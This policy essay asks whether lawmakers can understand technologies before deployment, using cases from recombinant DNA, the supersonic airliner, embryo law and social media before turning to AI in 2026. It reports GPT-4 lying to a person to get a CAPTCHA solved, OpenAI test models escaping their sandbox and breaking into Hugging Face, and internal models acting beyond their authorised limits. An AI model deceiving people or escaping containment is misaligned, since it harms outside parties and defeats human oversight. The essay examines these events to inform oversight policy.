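Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which ran to more than 300 pages, in six days in March 2020. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 criminal cases brought under it and found that police had charged every one wrongly. In the same month Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, by a unanimous vote in the Senate and a voice vote in the House. Its cash payments helped reduce poverty during a deep recession, but its loans to small businesses were poorly targeted. The economist David Autor and colleagues later estimated that only about a quarter to a third of the loan money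 went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Congress had accepted some waste in order to act quickly, which was easier to defend for payments than it would have been for police powers.

The bank rescue of 2008 had more real debate, although it took only two weeks. The Treasury first asked for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets, in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Members of Congress objected, constituents flooded their offices with calls, and on 29 September the House voted down a revised bill. The version that passed on 3 October included court review, an oversight panel and limits on executives' pay. Many economists credit the rescue with helping to stop the panic, and it cost taxpayers far less than $700 billion because banks repaid most of the money. It still remained deeply unpopular, partly because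 homeowners received much less help than banks.

Within weeks of the vote, the Treasury gave up on buying mortgage assets and bought shares in banks instead. Congress had written the law broadly enough to allow this, so the law remained usable when the crisis changed quickly. But legislators had spent their two weeks debating a plan that the government never carried out.

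## Whether lawmakers have understood technologies before they were in use

In 2008 Congress had two weeks to learn about a financial crisis that was already under way. Legislators have sometimes had months or years to learn about a new technology before the first product went on sale, so their record tests the claim that they cannot understand a technology until it is deployed. One clear case of early understanding would refute the claim, though it would not show how often legislators understand a technology that early.

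### The Cambridge review of recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them warned that an altered bacterium could spread disease. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how about 150 molecular biologists met in California in February 1975 and agreed on terms for resuming experiments they had voluntarily stopped. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines based largely on those discussions, before anyone had sold a product made with the technique.

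That same month, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper that Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. The city council held two crowded hearings. It voted 5 to 4 to halt the more dangerous experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it asked for a review board.

According to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, decided against a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of specialists, because the specialists were the people in dispute. He instead appointed residents, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. At least one member was already familiar with the argument. Sheldon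 Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who had criticised the research.

The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. On 7 February 1977, seven and a half months after the first hearing, the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments and required a specially weakened strain of bacteria for the next class down. Laboratories had to train their staff, investigate unusual illnesses among them and try to detect whether engineered bacteria were surviving in their intestines. A new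 city committee could inspect laboratories, and the health commissioner could close any that broke the rules.

Scientists on both sides of the dispute praised the board, which is some evidence that it understood what it was deciding. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the requirement for weakened bacteria was excessive.

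But the board had studied university research, and industry soon used the technique far more than universities did. Scheffler (2025) explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that academic experiments generally used less than 10 litres of bacterial culture, while drug manufacture could require thousands. The city accidentally repealed its rule in 1978, and the mistake came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Biogen wanted settled rules before spending millions of dollars on a building, and it helped the city write new ones.

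By then the argument was about money. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Councillor Sandra Graham asking why the city should pay for the profits of private industry. The revised ordinance of April 1981 made companies pay the cost of complying and set up a separate process for large-scale work. Scheffler counts about ninety local rules on recombinant DNA in the Boston area by 2024, many modelled on the Cambridge ordinance. A later version of that ordinance, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022), takes its definitions from the federal guidelines. If those change, the new definitions apply in Cambridge unless the health commissioner acts within sixty days.

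Cambridge therefore understood the hazard before it understood the industry. Laypeople also raised a problem that the experts had played down, as when Vellucci kept asking in 1976 what would go into the sewers. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, but its president still took water samples from the drains.

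### Congress and the supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to paying for a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Such an aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, the sonic boom. Congress knew about the boom from the start, since hearings between 1960 and 1963 had covered both it and engine noise, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), Princeton's online copy of a chapter from the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. Kennedy's proposal listed three reasons the government might have to stop: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and intolerable booms. The research institute that supplied his market estimates had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program."

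In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how the public would respond to sonic booms by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. The test gave officials good evidence before deployment, but they disagreed about what it meant. Government science advisers saw the results as a reason for doubt, while the FAA stayed optimistic and kept assuming that supersonic aircraft would fly at full speed over land.

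Boeing's design then grew to more than twice the weight Kennedy had proposed, with a louder sonic boom. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an official told the *New York Times*. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews, one by senior officials and one by outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin. Both were unfavourable, but Nixon went ahead, and his administration tried to keep the reviews secret. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' papers released, but Congress still approved the money by a wide margin that year.

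The votes changed after outsiders took the argument to the public. Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* traces the opposition from one Swedish aviation expert, Bo Lundberg, through a league run by the physicist William Shurcliff, to a national coalition in 1970. Shurcliff's league mailed members of Congress copies of a handbook on the sonic boom. The economist George Eads drew a map showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes for the aircraft than it would receive in contracts. In December 1970 the Senate voted against the funding. The following March the House rejected it by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported.

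Some of what Congress learned was misleading. Garwin testified that the aircraft would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. It would have measured 125 on a scale of perceived noise, against a limit of 108 for ordinary jets. The comparison was correct for sound energy, which grows tenfold with every 10 points (10¹·⁷ ≈ 50). But perceived noise only about doubles with every 10 points, so listeners would have found the aircraft roughly three times as noisy as one jumbo jet. Another witness, Russell Train, warned that water vapour from the engines might damage the ozone layer. Within a few years, scientists suspected that nitrogen oxides were the more serious danger and water vapour perhaps a lesser one.

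Congress was right about the main questions, however, and the evidence for this is unusually good because Britain and France built their own supersonic airliner. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered airline service, and the two governments never recovered its development costs.

The case is evidence against the claim that lawmakers cannot understand a technology before people use it. But Congress had most of the important facts in 1963 and spent nearly a billion dollars before acting on them, so information alone may achieve little.

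### Britain's embryo laws

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and on research using human embryos. One member, the embryologist Anne McLaren, taught the others how an embryo develops. The committee's 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, about when the first trace of the future spine appears. Three members opposed all research on embryos.

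In February 1985 the British House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop embryo research. The bill failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups spent the next five years explaining the research and its possible uses against inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. A general election had replaced some members between the two votes, so the change was not all due to persuasion.

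Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 came twelve years after the first IVF birth, but its rules on embryo research came much closer to preceding the technology they governed. The Act's 14-day limit on embryo research stayed in force for more than three decades, partly because it was so far ahead of what scientists could do. Two laboratories reported keeping embryos alive for nearly that long in 2016, the first to do so.

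Mitochondrial donation is a clearer case of lawmakers deciding on a technology before it was in use. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. If this DNA is faulty, doctors can move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A 2008 law let ministers permit such treatments later, subject to Parliament's approval. Expert panels reviewed the science three times between 2011 and 2014, and the fertility regulator consulted the public. The Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48, before anyone in the world had been born through the technique.

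Members knew how the method worked and what the ethical objections were, but they could not know how healthy the children would be. So Parliament required the regulator to license clinics and approve each patient. In July 2025, seventeen years after the 2008 Act, doctors in Newcastle published results from the first eight births, which showed low levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA in some of the babies.

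### Atomic energy and the effect of secrecy

Congress paid about $2 billion for the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. The rest found out in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The War Department soon prepared a bill to give the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy, and a House committee at first allowed one day for hearings. Scientists who had worked on the bomb protested. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon then started over, and the physicist Edward Condon advised and taught its members. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

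The central principle of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, civilian control, lasted. Congress partly ended the Act's government monopoly on nuclear materials and reactors in 1954, when it opened the industry to private companies. Secrecy led directly to one of the Act's mistakes, cutting off the exchange of nuclear information with Britain. President Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill in 1943 that the two countries would work together, but most senators had never heard of the agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that the law would have been different if they had known.

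Some of the people who built the atomic bomb understood the political problem before it was used, though people sometimes cite the bomb as proof that law can only come after a technology is in use. In June 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago warned the government that an unannounced attack with the bomb would start an arms race. Congress could not weigh that warning because the government had kept both the bomb and the warning secret from it. The case is a good reason to worry about internal deployment of AI, since a company can also keep its strongest system, and its staff's views of that system, from legislators.

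### Early rules that aimed at the wrong thing

Legislators can also act early but with a false picture of what is coming. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Members had in mind heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead, and the rules applied to the first light motor cars until 1896.

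The American ban on supersonic flight over land is a less obvious mistake. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, reports that the FAA introduced it in 1973 because surveys showed public concern about noise. Yet the rule limited speed rather than noise. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise standard, as Revell (2026) also reported in *'Lightning speed'*. Werner (2026), in *FAA Wants To Legalize Supersonic Flight If Sonic Booms Stay Quiet Enough*, explains that the government should regulate the strength of the boom because that is what bothers people.

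In 1973, a speed limit and a noise limit would have had much the same effect, because every large aircraft that flew faster than sound made a loud boom. The effects differed once engineers had ideas for quieter aircraft. For 53 years, American manufacturers had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic airliner, since the law would have kept it from flying at full speed on domestic routes. Nobody knows whether one would have appeared sooner under a noise standard. The FAA understood the harm but chose a poor measure of it, and critics make the same complaint about compute thresholds.

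### What a handful of cases can establish

These cases are a bad sample because they are famous. Historians write about a city that held dramatic hearings and seldom about the many councils that never noticed a technology. Calculating a success rate would require a list of technologies drawn up without knowing how they turned out and an agreed definition of "understood", and neither exists for these cases. The cases do refute the claim that legislators can never understand a technology before deployment, and they suggest some conditions under which it happens. In Cambridge and in the supersonic debate, experts disagreed in public, and somebody with no stake in the project had time to question them.

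AI lacks some of the other advantages of these earlier cases. The bacteria that the Cambridge board studied in 1976 had not changed by 1977, and the embryo committee's account of human development is still broadly right. If a committee spent seven and a half months studying a frontier model today, several developers would probably have surpassed that model by the time the committee reported. Governments also had more leverage in the older cases, because Harvard needed a building permit and Boeing needed public money. AI companies raise most of their money privately and can improve a model without anyone's permission.

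A general-purpose model also has no single use for a committee to study. Cambridge could ask whether one kind of bacterium would escape from one kind of laboratory, but it did much worse at predicting who would use the technique and on what scale. With AI, a large part of the problem is predicting who will use it and how widely, so legislators who want to prepare need forecasts as well as explanations.

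### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

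| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
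| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

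Forecasters were more accurate about AI's effect on the economy. Most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, so their errors don't fit a simple pattern of underestimating AI's capabilities and overestimating its use.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and some of his own were informal. The record looks better in Epoch AI's survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters because AI's hacking ability eventually persuaded Amodei to ask for binding rules.

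A legislature that had planned around superforecasters' median dates would have been late. Todd attributes much of his own error to not knowing whether a recent acceleration would last. Legislators drafting a law today face the same uncertainty about the next three years, and shifting every date earlier would not remove it. It would be safer to ask what the law should do both if progress is much faster than the median and if it stalls.

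AI may soon help with the forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how many attacks would be prevented if legislators required outside testing. Legislators mostly need answers to conditional questions. These forecasts are hard to score because a country either passes the law or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

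### What tests before release can tell a legislator

Testing gives the strongest evidence when it finds something. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published results from an outside group that had tested early versions. In one trial, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA and told him that it had a vision impairment. Anyone in Congress could have read on the day of release that a model had deceived a person to complete a task.

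Tests provide weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. The same testers found that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and surviving without human help, but they had not worked with the final version. A model may also do better with improved instructions, extra tools or more computing time, so a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not get it to succeed.

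Testing also has a statistical limit. If a model passes n independent tests without a dangerous failure, the highest failure rate p consistent with that result at 95% confidence comes from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million similar requests a day would lead to about 30,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and nobody can be sure of that for a new product.

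The Oklahoma City trial suggests a way to learn about some social effects in advance. The FAA measured how loud the sonic booms were and how people reacted to them, years before Boeing had a workable design. An education ministry could give a new tutoring model to fifty schools for two terms, keep fifty similar schools as a comparison, and test the pupils afterwards without the model. Legislators would learn a good deal about the effects on pupils, but very little about what happens to the labour market when every employer has the same model.

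### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, officials act out their response to an invented crisis. Other scenarios are only written, such as AI 2027 and a 2021 essay by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, about what the world might look like in 2026. Kokotajlo has since checked that essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But a detailed story can be right about the speed of events and wrong about the politics, and vivid details make a scenario feel more probable than it is.

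Exercises are better at exposing gaps in institutions than at predicting technology. In October 2016 about 950 British officials and emergency workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. The government did not publish the report until 2020, after Covid had arrived. The official Covid inquiry later found that Britain had prepared for the wrong disease. Planners had assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did, so they had given little thought to mass testing or lockdowns.

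Cygnus led officials to draft an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, and that draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. This helps explain how the government produced such a long law so quickly. Officials had more than three years to consider what powers they might need, but they never published the draft for debate.

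## What governments have learned from AI systems so far

Since Facebook opened in 2004, American legislators have had more than two decades to watch social media spread, use it themselves and hear from constituents about it. If governments learn through deployment, they should have learned a great deal. Deployment can produce new facts, and it can also make politicians pay attention to facts that specialists already had. These two effects are easy to confuse because either may lead to a law.

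### Two decades of social media

In 2004 lawmakers already knew some of the risks of social networks from earlier websites. In 1998, for example, Congress had restricted the collection of young children's data. Few people foresaw that foreign governments would use social networks to influence elections, or that feeds built to hold attention might harm teenagers, and both concerns came from experience.

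But users could not see some of the most important evidence. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress and the press internal documents, including the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Outside researchers had struggled to measure such effects because most teenagers joined at about the same time, leaving few people to compare them with. But Facebook had opened at American colleges in stages. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that got it earlier with those that got it later, and found that it had worsened students' mental health. A staged release can therefore produce good evidence, but they published this result in 2022, long after anyone could have used it to decide how Facebook should spread.

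Congress has still not passed a general law on social media. The Kids Online Safety Act, first introduced in 2022, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes children's online safety legislation as repeatedly stalled. Yet in 2024 Congress took only seven weeks to pass a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

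Lack of experience with social media does not explain why Congress did less to regulate it than other democracies, which had the same products and much the same evidence. The EU adopted broad rules for online platforms in 2022 and Britain did so in 2023, while Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts since December 2025. American legislators have to respect stronger constitutional protection for speech, and courts have blocked several state laws for violating it. Some critics blame lobbying instead. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, who believes Congress "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while states such as Texas and Utah acted.

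### What ChatGPT changed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, specialists had known for years that language models could write fluent falsehoods, repeat prejudices and produce working code. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and ChatGPT ran on a close relative of models that developers could already use. Experts therefore learned little from the release about what AI could do. But it let any senator try a capable model, and it showed how people would behave when one was free and easy to use, such as how readily students would let it write their essays.

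Political attention to AI grew quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, the EU hurried to amend its AI Act, and governments met for a summit on AI safety. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies in 2023 and, that October, issued an executive order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), agencies completed every task due within 270 days on schedule.

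Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). International meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption. In Congress, little came of a House task force's report or of Schumer's 2024 roadmap, which had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards.

More and more people used AI throughout this period, while the federal government became less interested in regulating it. Wider deployment evidently doesn't guarantee more regulation. Trump's advisers could use the same chatbots as Biden's, and they concluded that overregulation was the greater danger. The AI Safety Institute, one of the institutions from 2023, survived and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept working with companies to test models, which gave the government existing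 work to build on when its interest returned.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. The company gave access only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities by early June.

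Officials had reason to worry about AI and hacking before Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a deployed model, in attacks on about thirty organisations. That disclosure drew a much weaker federal response than Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview showed a large jump in ability, and outsiders could check its results because software makers can confirm for themselves whether a flaw exists.

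*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after the announcement. The White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. Then its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei, and the administration sped up policy work it had already begun, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Officials also wanted more federal agencies to have the model so the agencies could look for weaknesses in their own networks. On 5 May, several developers agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release.

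Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

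The White House had argued over how far to go. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at up to 90 days, and Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks before because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). David Sacks, his AI adviser, had just written that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America."

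People who knew what Mythos Preview could do still disagreed about the right policy, because the evidence had established that AI could be a serious hacking tool but not how much innovation the country should risk to control it. Amodei concluded that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, and welcomed the order only as an incremental step.

The order is also narrow, which reflects how it came about. It covers models based only on their cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it. British planners made a similar mistake before Covid, when they prepared for influenza. A government that acts on whichever danger has just become visible may do little about the next one.

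### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing internally had left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Safety researchers had warned about this kind of event for years, and some of the warnings came from inside the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. The incident was a real case of a company's internal test harming another business. A rule that applies only once a developer releases a model would have come too late to prevent it.

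The incident also affected people who already knew the arguments. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and the company paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Few people had better access to information about AI risk than Altman, so if he needed a vivid event before the danger felt real, it is not surprising that legislators did too.

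Congress responded within days. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing and incident reporting on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Some of this work had begun weeks earlier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published a discussion draft seven weeks before introducing the bill. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

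The incident mostly drew attention to existing ideas, but what happened next is better evidence of learning. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on keeping models contained because of what had happened at OpenAI. The incident would then change the bill's content as well as its prospects.

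None of these bills had become law by early December, and the November election delayed them more than any lack of information about AI did. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate legislation. Most members were about to leave Washington until after the election, and NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January.

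The White House acted first, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

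Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, of which the Hugging Face incident was one. The Accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for tougher federal rules if needed.

Federal action came sooner than it had after ChatGPT, when 11 months passed between the release and Biden's order. But the government again relied on voluntary commitments from companies, as it had three years earlier in 2023, even though it had much stronger evidence of danger this time. The 2023 commitments included a promise to let independent experts take part in testing before release.

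### Evidence without a general release

One of the two main lessons of 2026 came from Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use when the White House changed course. The other came from the July incident, which began in an internal evaluation. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Both cases are strong evidence that lawmakers can learn about an AI system before the public starts using it.

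A defender of iterative deployment could reply that officials believed Anthropic's announcement only because they had seen earlier models improve in public use. A report that a machine had found thousands of software flaws might have sounded absurd in 2021. This reply is plausible, and it supports learning from earlier, weaker models, but it does not require releasing the dangerous one.

Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would also have shown governments how many criminals would use it and how well hospitals and banks could defend themselves, but some attacks would have succeeded. Restricted access let defenders test the model on real software and fix some of the flaws first. Governments learned less about misuse this way, but enough to decide that they had a problem.

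The Hugging Face incident only partly counts as learning in advance, because the models had already broken into someone else's systems. A report of the same behaviour in a sealed test might have received far less attention. Unlike ordinary benchmark results, both events involved real software that mattered to people outside the company. That may be what persuades politicians, whether or not the model is on sale.

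### Learning about systems that stay inside companies

When the strongest systems stay inside companies, legislators depend heavily on what the companies tell them. Axios traces the growing pressure on government to three disclosures: Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, its June report on how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing, and OpenAI's July account of the Hugging Face incident. Each company chose what to include and when to publish, though OpenAI had less choice because Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face did not know at the time who was responsible.

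At first OpenAI gave few details about the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. By September OpenAI had published what it called a detailed report. Members of Congress wanted more than the company's own account.

Dozens of members of Congress, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. Both companies replied, but neither handed over the logs the members had requested, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). In the letter to Anthropic, the members asked how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits, and whether the company had told anyone. Casar wrote that Anthropic did not address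 the question. A company may have good security reasons for withholding raw logs, but it is harder to see why it could not say how many times this had happened, or that it did not know.

Casar belongs to the minority party in the House, so he could ask for answers but had little power to compel them. Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened his own investigation on 10 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour.

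The number Casar wanted matters because legislators can't infer how often incidents happen from the ones they hear about. If they know of two serious incidents in a year, the total is probably about two if companies disclose nine in ten, but about twenty if companies disclose one in ten. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because a company that admits a problem gets letters and hearings while one that stays silent looks safer.

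Employees are another source of information. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. Investors may also receive warnings that legislators do not. Basu describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Securities law gives companies a strong reason to warn investors of such risks, but companies write prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits and need not explain in them how an unreleased model behaves.

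Government testing can produce better evidence, but that evidence does not necessarily reach the legislature. Under the June order, the tests are classified and the details of the framework were confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a list of a model's best hacking techniques would help criminals. But if Congress and the public can't see the rules for choosing and testing models, they can't judge whether the government is testing for the right things.

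Some states have begun to require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Legislators can learn from such reports about a model's abilities, the company's security and how far the company has automated its research. They will learn much less about how the model would affect schools or the job market, because a few thousand AI researchers do not use it as the public would. This gap could be large in a fast takeoff, since newer systems might replace the most capable ones before the company released them.

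### Lawmakers who rarely use AI

Legislators learn little from a publicly released AI system if they don't use it. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, answered, "Heavens no." Senator James Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it personally either. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that controls spending, said she needed a "primer on AI".

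Several colleagues thought this was a serious problem. Senator John Hickenlooper, who is 74, said he used AI "for everything" and could hardly believe that any senator didn't use it. Representative Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

Others replied that they didn't need to use AI themselves. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more. In a statement, Representative Frank Pallone compared AI to heroin, which legislators can regulate without trying it. He is right that nobody needs to use a product to decide whether it needs rules, but drug regulators have data from trials and hospitals instead of personal experience. The equivalent data on AI is often missing or held by the companies.

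Limited experience with AI may even be misleading. Kaine told the reporters that the only AI he really knew was a tool that summarised emails and often got them wrong. Someone who judged AI by that tool would badly underestimate what a frontier model could do.

The interviews show that nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, several people with great influence over American law had barely tried AI. They can't show what share of American politicians use it, because two dozen people are only about 4% of the 585 members of Congress and governors, and the reporters did not choose them at random. They also don't establish that older politicians use AI less, especially since Hickenlooper and Beyer are among the keenest users. Some of the answers may also be wrong, because people use AI without noticing it, for instance in search results.

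It is less clear how much legislators' decisions would improve if they used chatbots regularly. They would have a better sense of what chatbots do well and badly, and might be harder to fool with exaggerated claims in either direction. But a senator who used Claude every day in early 2026 would not have discovered what Mythos Preview could do, and no public chatbot would have shown what was happening in OpenAI's tests.

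## Technical expertise inside legislatures

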